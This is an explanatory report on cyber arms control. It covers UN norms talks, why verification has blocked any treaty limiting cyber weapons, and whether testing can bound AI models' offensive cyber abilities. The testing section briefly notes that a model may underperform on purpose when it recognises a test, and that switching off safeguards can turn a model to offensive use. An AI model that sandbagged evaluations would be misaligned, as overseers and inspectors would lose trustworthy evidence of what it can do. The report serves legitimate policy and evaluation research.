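The UN talks that produced the eleven norms began in 1998 with a Russian proposal for a binding agreement. The first expert group failed in 2004 because of US opposition, and the 2017 group also ended without a report, after Cuba and others objected to wording on self-defence and humanitarian law. Two reports in 2021 restored some agreement. In March a working group open to all UN members endorsed the norms. In May a smaller expert group explained how to carry out each norm, and stated more clearly than any earlier UN cyber report that humanitarian law applies in armed conflict.

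The next working group finished in July 2025 and mostly repeated what states had already agreed. The *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) reaffirms the norms and that the Charter applies, but omits explicit wording on humanitarian law. A year later, 33 states, including Brazil, Egypt and Germany, publicly regretted that omission.

The report does discuss AI as a threat, noting that AI models have made malicious activity easier and that AI systems and their training data need to be secure. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the European Union and several developing countries wanted to give such threats priority, while the United States and Israel considered a detailed treatment outside the group's mandate.

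The main achievement of the 2025 report was a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in New York on 20–24 July 2026. Delegates from many countries warned that AI automates the search for security flaws and lets less skilled attackers do more, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Some asked the forum not to duplicate work on AI elsewhere in the UN. The meeting adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027 but no new rules.

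Procedure took up much of the first year. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that in March, Russia, China, Iran and others objected to letting the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, choose the leaders of two smaller working groups. López's choices eventually went ahead. One group, led by Australia and Egypt, will discuss new threats to critical infrastructure, and the other will help countries build expertise. Both are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

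States also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, without having to give reasons, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026). Many of those organisations run networks or respond to attacks, so the forum has lost people who could tell diplomats what AI attackers are doing. Decisions need consensus, so any member can veto them. EU Cyber Direct thinks the forum should aim for practical results, such as a working directory of emergency contacts, and that its first five years should not be judged by whether it produces a treaty.

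### The dispute over a binding treaty

Russia pressed for a treaty again in July, arguing that voluntary norms leave states free to do as they like. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from a Russian information-security association that takes part in the talks, says binding obligations could also help stop the spread of malicious software and hardware. Russia and China have argued that explicit references to the law of war would legitimise fighting in cyberspace, which they think should be a zone of peace. China has since become more open to discussing how the law applies.

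Western governments suspect other motives. Lewis writes that Russia's original aim was to restrain the United States in a military technology where Russia was far behind. Russia and China also define the problem more broadly than Western states do. In 2011, they and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct that would have committed countries to curb information that undermines other countries' political and social stability. Western governments saw this as a licence for censorship.

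They also argue that a treaty is unnecessary. South Korea told the July meeting that existing law is sufficient and that states should work on applying it, and Israel rejected a new instrument for similar reasons. The 33 states that regretted the 2025 report responded to the "zone of peace" argument by saying that applying humanitarian law does not make cyber war more likely, and that failing to apply it leaves civilians less protected.

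Many smaller countries have a more practical reason for wanting to wait. Kiribati, which sent three people to the meeting, said that three years of negotiating the cybercrime convention had taken nearly all of its delegation's capacity without making its networks any safer. It would rather train its lawyers in existing law first. Cameroon was more open to new obligations, provided that states first agree that existing law has gaps.

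Russia is right that the voluntary norms have done little to restrain powerful states. But its own record weakens its case for a treaty. Western governments blame it for the 2015 blackout and NotPetya, and a binding agreement would not have made its role in either easier to prove. According to Lewis, some Western states were not unhappy when the talks on the law of war stalled, because that left their own cyber operations free of further limits. He concludes that no major power is willing to give up offensive operations.

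### Could the cyber norms carry over to military AI?

The UN discusses military AI separately from cyber operations. Governments held their first informal exchanges on it in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes these exchanges as a possible start for a permanent forum, though the great powers are reluctant to write rules together. The UNIDIR study *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, September 2026) examines what diplomats in those talks could learn from the cyber talks, especially about cooperation, accountability and building confidence. It does not extend the eleven norms to any AI system.

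Some of the norms would be easier to apply to AI-enabled operations than others. A promise not to damage hospitals or power grids makes sense whether a person or an AI agent runs the attack. The norm against spreading malicious tools would need much more work, because states would have to decide which models it covers and what a developer must do before releasing one.

It is also unclear which forum should do that work. UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* points out that governing the use of AI in cyber operations does not fit neatly into the framework the Global Mechanism inherited. López also co-chairs the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, and EU Cyber Direct sees this as a chance to connect the two subjects. But the Dialogue's mandate excludes military uses, so governments could not discuss limits on AI-enabled cyber weapons there.

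## Why has no treaty limited cyber weapons?

States have agreed to limit battleships, missiles, poison gas and nuclear tests, but as of December 2026 no treaty limits which cyber weapons a state may own. The usefulness of cyber weapons doesn't fully explain this, since governments also found missiles useful and limited them anyway. Political scientists have suggested that there is no treaty because nobody could check a cyber agreement without learning unrelated secrets.

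### Inspections that reveal too much

When two rivals both buy weapons, they often end up poorer without either gaining an advantage, so both would be better off agreeing to buy fewer. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they rarely agree because inspectors who could verify the agreement would also see how well each state's bases are defended and what other weapons it has. The paper calls this the trade-off between transparency and security. It argues that the usual explanation, fear that the other side will cheat in secret, doesn't fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

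They set it out as a game between two states. In each round one state can secretly invest in a weapon, while the other watches for signs of it. Under an agreement, the first state receives concessions for as long as nobody catches it arming. It will keep its word only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret investment produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a failed attempt. S is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. δ is slightly less than 1 and gives later gains a little less weight than immediate ones. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected profit.

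As an invented example, suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, and ignore δ. If a round of cheating has a 10 percent chance of success, monitoring must catch at least a third of failed attempts. If the chance is 20 percent, it must catch about 88 percent. Weapons that a state can make quickly, such as an exploit that an AI agent can write in hours, therefore need much closer monitoring.

If satellites and spies can't detect cheating reliably enough to deter it, the state has to let inspectors in. Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but what the other side learns from them also improves its chances in a war. If it learns enough, it would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is low enough that the other side wouldn't gain by attacking.

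Past negotiations fit this explanation fairly well. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so France wanted inspections. Britain refused them, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it didn't want anyone to know.

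In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a narrower method, in which a sensor at a missile plant could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the same trade-off contributed to the Iraq War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the sites inspectors wanted to see included the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

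### Which technologies have states managed to limit?

Coe and Vaynman mention in passing that warships should be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons. A 2023 study tested this kind of claim across 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from early firearms to drones. It used two properties of these technologies to explain the record of agreements to limit them.

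The first is distinguishability, which is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A warship has armour and large guns, while a dangerous germ is invisible.
- **Development pathway.** Military and civilian versions may need different factories and methods, or the same ones.
- **Deployment.** Armed forces may keep the technology in places, or use it in ways, that civilians don't.
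- **Speed of conversion.** The longer it takes to turn a civilian version into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

The second property is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Integration is high when the technology does many different jobs and each extra unit is cheap. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely, and if integration is also high, they learn more secrets by doing so.

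Some technologies changed over time, so the 24 technologies produced 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases: long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites. The technology put few obstacles in the way of agreements. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and tanks. States relied on spying or on restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements succeeded, often with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970. Only one agreement, on biological weapons, and it has no inspections. |

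The study calls the bottom right-hand box the dead zone. The best evidence for it is satellites, which moved into it over time. In 1967 American officials were confident they could tell a scientific satellite from a nuclear weapon in orbit, and the superpowers banned orbital nuclear weapons without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet side wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about other American systems.

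A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. The 2023 study gives more weight to a change in the missiles, which by then sat in underground silos, while civilian space rockets grew larger and took off from well-known launch pads. Both changes probably helped. The distinction between them matters for cyber weapons because a better sensor is useful only if there is something for it to detect.

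The study covers only five cases, and its researchers relied on their own judgment to grade each technology as high or low. The evidence on cyber weapons is also indirect. Records show American officials struggling with how to verify an anti-satellite ban, but talks on a cyber treaty never reached that stage. Russia raised the idea of a treaty again before Barack Obama's visit to Moscow in July 2009. The United States did not support it and urged Russia to sign the Budapest Convention on cybercrime instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Weighing the Case For a Convention to Limit Cyberwarfare*.

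Verification may never have been what prevented a treaty. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the general point that two sides must be open to a deal before it is worth asking how to check one. But willingness can change. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, despite vague definitions and unequal gains, after coming to see their own interests differently.

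### A missile silo, a nuclear reactor and an exploit

In the 1970s, Soviet and American missile silos were hardened shafts at isolated military sites, and each superpower could count the other's by satellite. Civilian rockets did not need silos, and nobody could convert a civilian launch pad into one quickly or without being seen by satellite. Long-range missiles also had only one military job, so the other side learned little about the rest of the armed forces by counting silos.

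A nuclear reactor is much harder to judge from outside. The same plant can make electricity and plutonium for bombs, and the civilian and military processes differ only near the final steps. The more material a country accumulates, the faster it could switch to making weapons. Inspectors therefore have to go inside. States accept this because reactors are few, expensive and separate from most other military and economic activity. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not expect inspections to expose the rest of the country's defences.

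An exploit, like a nuclear reactor, can have civilian or military uses, but it needn't be kept at a separate site. It may be a few pages of code. A security firm testing a client's defences can write the same code as an army preparing an attack, using the same methods, and store it on the same kind of computer. Civilian code can be turned to military use immediately, because only the user and the target change. Each exploit works only against particular software, but inspectors looking for hidden exploits would have to search the computers a government uses for everything else, and would learn how to break into them.

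### What makes software harder still

Software also creates problems that the grid doesn't capture, starting with the need to define what a treaty would limit. Pleil (2024), in *Don’t sanction cyberweapons — sanction how they’re used*, points out that a treaty can ban landmines but not computers or USB sticks. Even if states agreed on a definition, they would learn little from counting weapons, because a hundred exploits for obsolete software may be less useful than one for the system that runs a rival's power supply.

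It is almost impossible for a state to prove that it has destroyed a cyber weapon, because software can be copied. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles, and inspectors were there to confirm it. A state that deletes an exploit in front of inspectors shows only that one copy is gone. Other copies may be on a backup drive or on a server in a country outside the treaty.

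An exploit can also lose its value when an inspector sees it, whereas a missile still works after it has been counted. Seeing the exploit reveals the flaw it uses, so the inspector's government could fix that flaw at home, or keep quiet and use the exploit against others. According to *Cyber Warfare*, some researchers call cyber weapons single-use for a similar reason, since an attack shows the victims what to fix. That overstates the problem, because many owners install fixes slowly. EternalBlue did its worst damage after Microsoft had issued a fix. Still, a state that showed its best exploits to a rival could expect them to stop working against that rival, where they mattered most.

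*Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023) describes a design called ExTRUST that may offer a partial way around this. States would compare their stores of exploits through a cryptographic calculation that reveals only the flaws they have in common. They could then get those flaws fixed without either side losing an advantage over the other. The design wouldn't affect exploits that only one state has, which are usually the ones it most wants to keep, and it wouldn't stop a state from leaving exploits out of the comparison.

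Monitoring from a distance is harder too. A satellite can photograph a missile base without touching it, but the nearest cyber equivalent is to break into the other side's networks. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) observes that a state that discovers such an intruder can't tell whether it is there to check the treaty, do routine spying or prepare an attack. Monitoring could then cause the kind of crisis the treaty was supposed to prevent.

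Borghard and Lonergan, then at the US Army Cyber Institute, see verification as one of four obstacles to a treaty. States also find it hard to measure each other's strength in cyberspace, because it depends more on skill than on anything they can count. They can't predict what new techniques will do, whereas new nuclear weapons took years to develop and rivals could often watch. Violations are also hard to punish, because they may come to light long afterwards and not every member can confirm who was responsible. Measuring strength and predicting the effects of new techniques would still be hard even if inspectors could go everywhere, so solving the transparency problem might not be enough.

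### What ten experts said

For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (2023), Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter interviewed ten experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland in December 2021 and January 2022. Some researched arms control or cybersecurity, and others worked on policy. The interviewers asked open questions and sorted the answers by theme.

The experts raised the lack of a definition and a lack of political will much more often than any other obstacle. More than half mentioned the lack of a definition. One rejected the term "cyberweapon", arguing that a weapon releases physical energy and a cyberattack tool is just a script. Another thought a definition was possible but extremely hard to write, because a tool's technical features rarely show whether it is for good or bad purposes. One expert thought governments are still exploring what cyber tools can do for them and expect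 that rivals would sign a treaty and cheat.

When the interviewers asked about the main obstacles, the experts tended to mention politics and definitions. Verification and dual use came up more when the conversation turned to how a treaty would work in practice. This gives some support to the view that a treaty depends first on governments' willingness, though the experts also thought governments were unwilling partly because they could not check on each other.

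Reinhold and colleagues conclude that states should ban certain uses of cyber tools instead of the tools themselves. A rule against disabling hospitals doesn't require anyone to define a cyber weapon, and it doesn't go out of date when attackers change their methods. Security firms could keep their tools, and no state would have to open its networks to inspectors. One interviewee summed up the approach as "behavioral regulation, not technology regulation". The 2023 study of 24 technologies suggests the same approach for anything in the dead zone. However, other states can respond only after the damage is done, which is a serious drawback if an attack could cause mass casualties. Such a ban would also depend on identifying the attacker.

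It is unclear how widely experts share this preference. Reinhold and colleagues did not count how many of their ten interviewees favoured it, and they warn that the interviews do not represent a consensus. Most of the interviewees were political scientists, and some had written the literature the study started from, so their agreement with that literature is weaker evidence than it looks. The interviews also took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before AI agents could run an intrusion.

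### Why do chemical weapons have inspectors when biological weapons do not?

Chemical and biological weapons are a useful comparison because treaties ban both, even though much of the material and equipment used to make them also has peaceful uses. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their activities with chemicals on three lists, arranged by danger, and inspectors visit both military sites and civilian factories. By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes in total.

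The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or an ally may have a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people.

Quantity explains part of the difference. An expert whom Reinhold and colleagues interviewed noted that a military chemical programme needs hundreds or thousands of tonnes of agent and a way to load it into munitions, which gives inspectors a lot to look for. A sample of a germ fits in a vial, and a state can grow more with equipment that also makes vaccines, so it can destroy its stock before an inspection and replace it afterwards.

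The rest of the difference comes from what inspectors would learn. Only specialised military units handled chemical weapons, so inspections exposed little about other forces. But chemical companies worried about their trade secrets and pressed for limits on inspections. Negotiators responded with managed access, which lets a site cover unrelated equipment if it answers the inspectors' questions some other way.

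Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a similar inspection system in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that visits would endanger biodefence work and commercial secrets without catching determined cheats. This is almost exactly the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between detecting violations and protecting secrets.

Cyber weapons look much more like the biological case. The expert who described chemical plants said that a cyber programme "could literally be one laptop". Some interviewees still wanted to borrow the chemical convention's general-purpose criterion. Under this criterion, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine. But quantity is often the best clue to intent, and it doesn't help with software,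 because one copy of an exploit is enough for either a test or an attack.

Inspections have limits even where states accept them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine again in March 2017.

### The case for narrower agreements

Maurer (2018), in *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause*, answers pessimists with the history of nuclear weapons. In 1946 checking a nuclear agreement seemed so difficult that the United States proposed an international authority to control the world's uranium, from mining to use. The Soviet Union refused. Over the next few decades scientists and governments developed ways to verify agreements. American aircraft with radiation sensors detected the first Soviet test in 1949. In 1963 the superpowers banned nuclear tests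 in the air, at sea and in space, but not underground, where they couldn't reliably detect them. Better seismographs later made an underground ban practical, and the comprehensive ban that states negotiated in 1996 uses a worldwide network of sensors to help inspectors decide where to look.

Maurer is right that people had to develop the means of verifying nuclear agreements. But a nuclear explosion shakes the ground and releases radioactive material whether or not the state responsible wants it to, which gave scientists something to detect, while a stored exploit emits no signal. The history of nuclear verification is more encouraging about the aspects of cyber weapons that do leave traces, such as attacks and large computing facilities. It also shows that states can ban what they can check and leave the rest for later.

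Andrew Futter's *Cyber arms control* (European Leadership Network, 2020) attributes much of the difficulty to trying to control "cyber" before defining it. For Futter, arms control includes any step that makes states less likely to start fighting or limits the damage if they do, even if it isn't a binding treaty. He thinks each cyber agreement should address a single issue, and that agreements will probably combine formal and informal commitments.

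*Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, a 2024 study from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion and recommends a "toolbox" of measures for specific threats. One of its models is the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which had 113 members in early 2024. Before exporting arms, a member must consider whether the buyer is likely to use them for war crimes or other serious abuses, and members report their exports each year. The treaty does not limit how many weapons a state may own, and it has no inspectors. This avoids the transparency problem because nobody has to look inside a foreign base. But each government judges its own exports, and the treaty has no explicit enforcement mechanism. Russia and India never joined, and the United States signed but withdrew its support in 2019.

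These proposals counter the claim that no cyber agreement is possible, but not the narrower claim that states can't verify limits on possessing cyber weapons. Borghard and Lonergan, who are pessimistic about arms control, also recommend confidence-building measures, so the two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They differ mainly over whether modest agreements could lead to stricter ones, as the partial nuclear test ban did. Nobody has yet found a tool that could help verify cyber limits the way seismographs help verify limits on nuclear tests.

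### Does frontier AI change the answer?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, might give treaty inspectors something physical to monitor. Training such a model takes a data centre with many thousands of specialised chips and a very large supply of electricity. Satellites can see the buildings, and few companies can afford them. An important part of the most advanced cyber weapons would then depend on these data centres, as a navy depends on shipyards.

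But having a visible building is only one of the four attributes of distinguishability, and the other three haven't improved. The same training produces a model's ability to write business software and to find flaws in it. Companies run both kinds of work on the same chips. AISI's tests showed that converting a model to offensive use can be as quick as switching off its safeguards. A data centre is therefore more like a reactor than a missile silo, because outsiders can see that it exists but not what it is for.

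The comparison with a reactor fails on integration, because reactors stand apart from the rest of the economy, while one AI model may serve banks, hospitals, software companies and an army at the same time. An inspector who could read its users' requests would learn secrets about all of them, and one who could copy the weights would have the weapon. The 2023 study predicted, for similar reasons, that controls on military AI would face insurmountable difficulties. It argued that a system's purpose is hidden in its code, and that states would not let rivals examine code on which so much else depends.

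That argument is strong against an agreement that bans only military models, but weaker against a limit that covers civilian and military models alike. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned the production of all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to check than limits on military ones alone. But they would have had to give up the vehicles' value to the economy, which might have been too great a sacrifice. A limit on how much compute anyone may use to train a model would work in the same way. Inspectors would only have to measure the compute, perhaps with a device as narrow as the sensor at the missile plant, if engineers can build one, but states would have to decide how much civilian progress to give up.

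Even this would cover only the training stage. Copies of a finished model and the exploits it finds would remain deep in the dead zone. The best time to verify would therefore be before a dangerous model exists, when governments have the least evidence of what it will be able to do.

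## Can testing show what an AI model is able to attack?

Governments could get better evidence by testing each model when its developer finishes it. Breaking into a practice network proves that a model can do so, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with more time, better tools or another try. Under an agreement limiting dangerous models, inspectors would often have to confirm that a model lacks an ability, which is much harder than confirming that it has one.

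### How testers measure cyber ability

The simplest tests are isolated tasks known as capture-the-flag challenges. A tester hides a secret string of text on a machine, and the model has to exploit a flaw to read it. A short program checks the answer, so no human judgement is needed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) drew on results from 71 such tasks at AISI. The tasks are easy to repeat, but they become too easy as models improve. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always solved the longest tasks in AISI's collection, which take a skilled person up to 12 hours, so AISI could not tell from them how long a task either model could handle.

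A cyber range tests whether a model can link many steps into one attack. Testers can count the steps the model completes, so they can measure its progress even when the attack fails. AISI's other ranges, such as Zero Energy, have had no staff responding to alarms.

In an expert-led trial, a few specialists watch a model work on a realistic problem and help when something irrelevant to the test gets in its way, such as a crashed server. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that a few closely watched runs are well suited to looking for the most a model can do, and that testers need large samples only to measure its average performance. Testers can also use real software with no planted flaws as the target. Irregular included real software and hardware in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with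 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Even a success needs checking, because the model may have seen the solution during training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of this in about half of 31 models. Testers therefore keep their best tasks secret. If the task was new to the model and the log shows how it got in, the result is hard to dispute.

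### Why a failure proves little

A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most it can do. Part of elicitation is setting the inference budget, the number of tokens (word fragments) the model may read and write in each attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 percent of its tasks only when testers raised this budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger budget cost about $10 each on average, which almost any attacker could afford.

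Models can handle much longer tasks when they are given more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with 2.5 million tokens the best models could reliably do cyber tasks that take a person about 2 hours, and with 50 million, tasks that take about 14 hours. No model completed AISI's 32-step cyber range on a budget below 30 million tokens.

Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones, so a limit that was high enough for last year's models can understate what this year's can do. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that government testers from several countries found in July 2025 that doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference to two models' performance. An inspectorate that had set its token limit on that evidence would have missed much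 of what models could do a year later.

AISI's remedy is to test at several budgets and see whether the score stops rising. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit, although McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on time or on the number of steps can also make a score level off. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that scores on AISI's ranges had not levelled off.

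The tools a model is given also affect its results. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that differences in elicitation, which includes the choice of tools, had a much larger effect than differences between model versions on some tasks. Sometimes the test itself is faulty. Seah and colleagues had an AI model scan the logs of one set of tasks, and it flagged problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks but very few of the easy ones. Some failures on the hard tasks may therefore reflect the set-up and not the models.

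Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further after the test, so *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It recommends that developers publish the test conditions along with the score and, for open-weight models, try thoroughly to elicit the model's capabilities before release. A model may also underperform on purpose, either because its developer trained it to or because it has learned to recognise tests.

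The people who design a test also limit what it can show. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that evaluators cannot certify finer distinctions than they can perceive. This affects cyber tests less than most, because a program can check whether the model obtained a password. But people still choose which test networks to build, and a model may be able to attack a kind of system that nobody thought to include.

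### How many failures are enough?

Suppose a model tries the same attack 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. At 95 percent confidence, the highest rate that testers can't rule out is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The model could therefore still succeed about one time in seven.

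A much lower success rate can also be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model has a 3 percent chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. But an inspector who tested the same model 20 times would see no successes more than half the time.

| Failures in a row | Highest true success rate testers can't rule out | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
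|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

Published tests tend to fall near the top of this table. AISI gave several older models only about five attempts each at the full budget on its 32-step range. None finished the range, but five failures alone would be compatible with a success rate of 45 percent. The number of steps completed also helps, because a model that never gets near the end is unlikely to have such a high rate.

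Money is not the main obstacle to running more attempts. At $10 each, 6,000 attempts at an isolated task would cost about $60,000. The cheaper of the two models that beat AISI's hardest range had a median cost of $168 per attempt. At that price, 6,000 attempts would cost about $1 million, which a government could pay if it mattered enough.

The bigger problem is that the calculation covers only one task under one set of conditions. Six thousand failures with poor tools don't show how the model would do with good ones. The attempts may not be independent either. If a model fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it will probably fail every time, and so will an attacker who uses it 100 times on the same target. But that attacker could try 100 different targets instead. Chance does play a large part in some results. In the July 2025 tests, one of the two models solved 45 of the 79 tasks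 on some attempts but not on others.

### How inspectors told two missiles apart

Inspectors of physical weapons have sometimes avoided this problem by measuring something the weapon needs. The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had a longer range. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, which American negotiators worried might conceal an SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that the SS-20 had three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one. To distinguish the two missiles, the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the fast neutrons from the canister.

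A detector gives a different reading for three warheads than for one, so inspectors could identify the missile without opening the canister. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, designed the detector in the late 1980s, and inspectors later used it under the START and New START treaties to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear, according to Sandia Lab News.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI testing with nuclear inspection. Nuclear inspectors measure physical quantities that trained experts on both sides can check against objective standards. Nobody knows of a quantity in a model's weights that would show whether it can attack a power grid. Some researchers try to infer what a model can do from its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods don't yet give conclusive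 evidence that all AI experts would accept.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) states that putting an upper bound on an AI's capabilities is "not currently feasible", and that a test score can only show a need for further investigation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do certain dangerous tasks. Partly for this reason, much of the work on verification does not try to establish what a model can do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), for example, compares ten methods, all of them ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres.

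An agreement could still place controls on any model that completes an agreed attack in testing, and the evidence would be hard to deny. It could also leave a safety margin by testing for easier skills that a dangerous attack would require. AISI's results suggest that the margin would have to be wide, since a larger budget alone let a model do tasks seven times as long.

A stricter rule would put the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar before it released Astra. After early tests, it was unable to rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" cyber threshold, so it did more testing of its safeguards and security. Scher similarly suggests allowing chips to run only models on an approved list. But developers of the most capable models may never be able to meet that burden, so a rule meant for dangerous models could cover every leading one.

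### What government institutes have tested together

Governments have run joint cyber tests, but only with friendly states. According to AISI (2026), their AI institutes formed a network in 2024 whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Russia are not members.

The network has published three joint exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Britain's AISI led the cyber part of the July exercise. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two openly available models on two public collections of tasks, Cybench and Intercode. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 generally easier ones. The testers gave each model ten tries per task with the same tools and budget, then changed one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse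 the results.

The choice of tasks affected the scores more than anything else the testers varied. The stronger model solved about two thirds of the Intercode tasks but about a tenth of those in Cybench. Two inspectorates could therefore follow the same procedure and reach opposite verdicts if they picked different tasks.

The United States did not take part in the July exercise, although the testers used the US institute's version of Cybench. In December 2025 the institutes met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They issued a best-practice document in 2026. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a November 2026 review of the network's exercises, found no published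 joint exercise after July 2025.

The July cyber tests also did not involve the hardest part of testing a rival's model, which is protecting secrets. Every participant could freely get both models, including their weights, and the tasks were public too.

### How could rivals test a model together?

Rivals have run joint weapons tests before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were deadlocked over whether they could verify a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear explosions. They agreed to let each other's experts measure one test in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk (The Moscow Times, 2018). The American team placed a cable in the ground near the Soviet device and measured how quickly the explosion crushed the cable.

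In a joint test of an AI model, the state that owned the model would first register a fingerprint of its weights, a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from the weights file. Changing even one weight produces a different string. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a version called a commitment. It is hiding, so nobody can learn anything about the weights from it, and binding, so the owner can't later pass off another model as the registered one. A rival learns only that the model exists and roughly when its owner registered it.

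Fingerprinting uses well-established cryptography, but a matching fingerprint proves only that two files are the same, not that a state has registered its best model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests re-running part of the training to check where the weights came from, which would require much more access. Routine updates also change the fingerprint, and inspectors couldn't safely ignore them because a newer version may be more capable. When AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, only the newer one completed both of AISI's cyber ranges.

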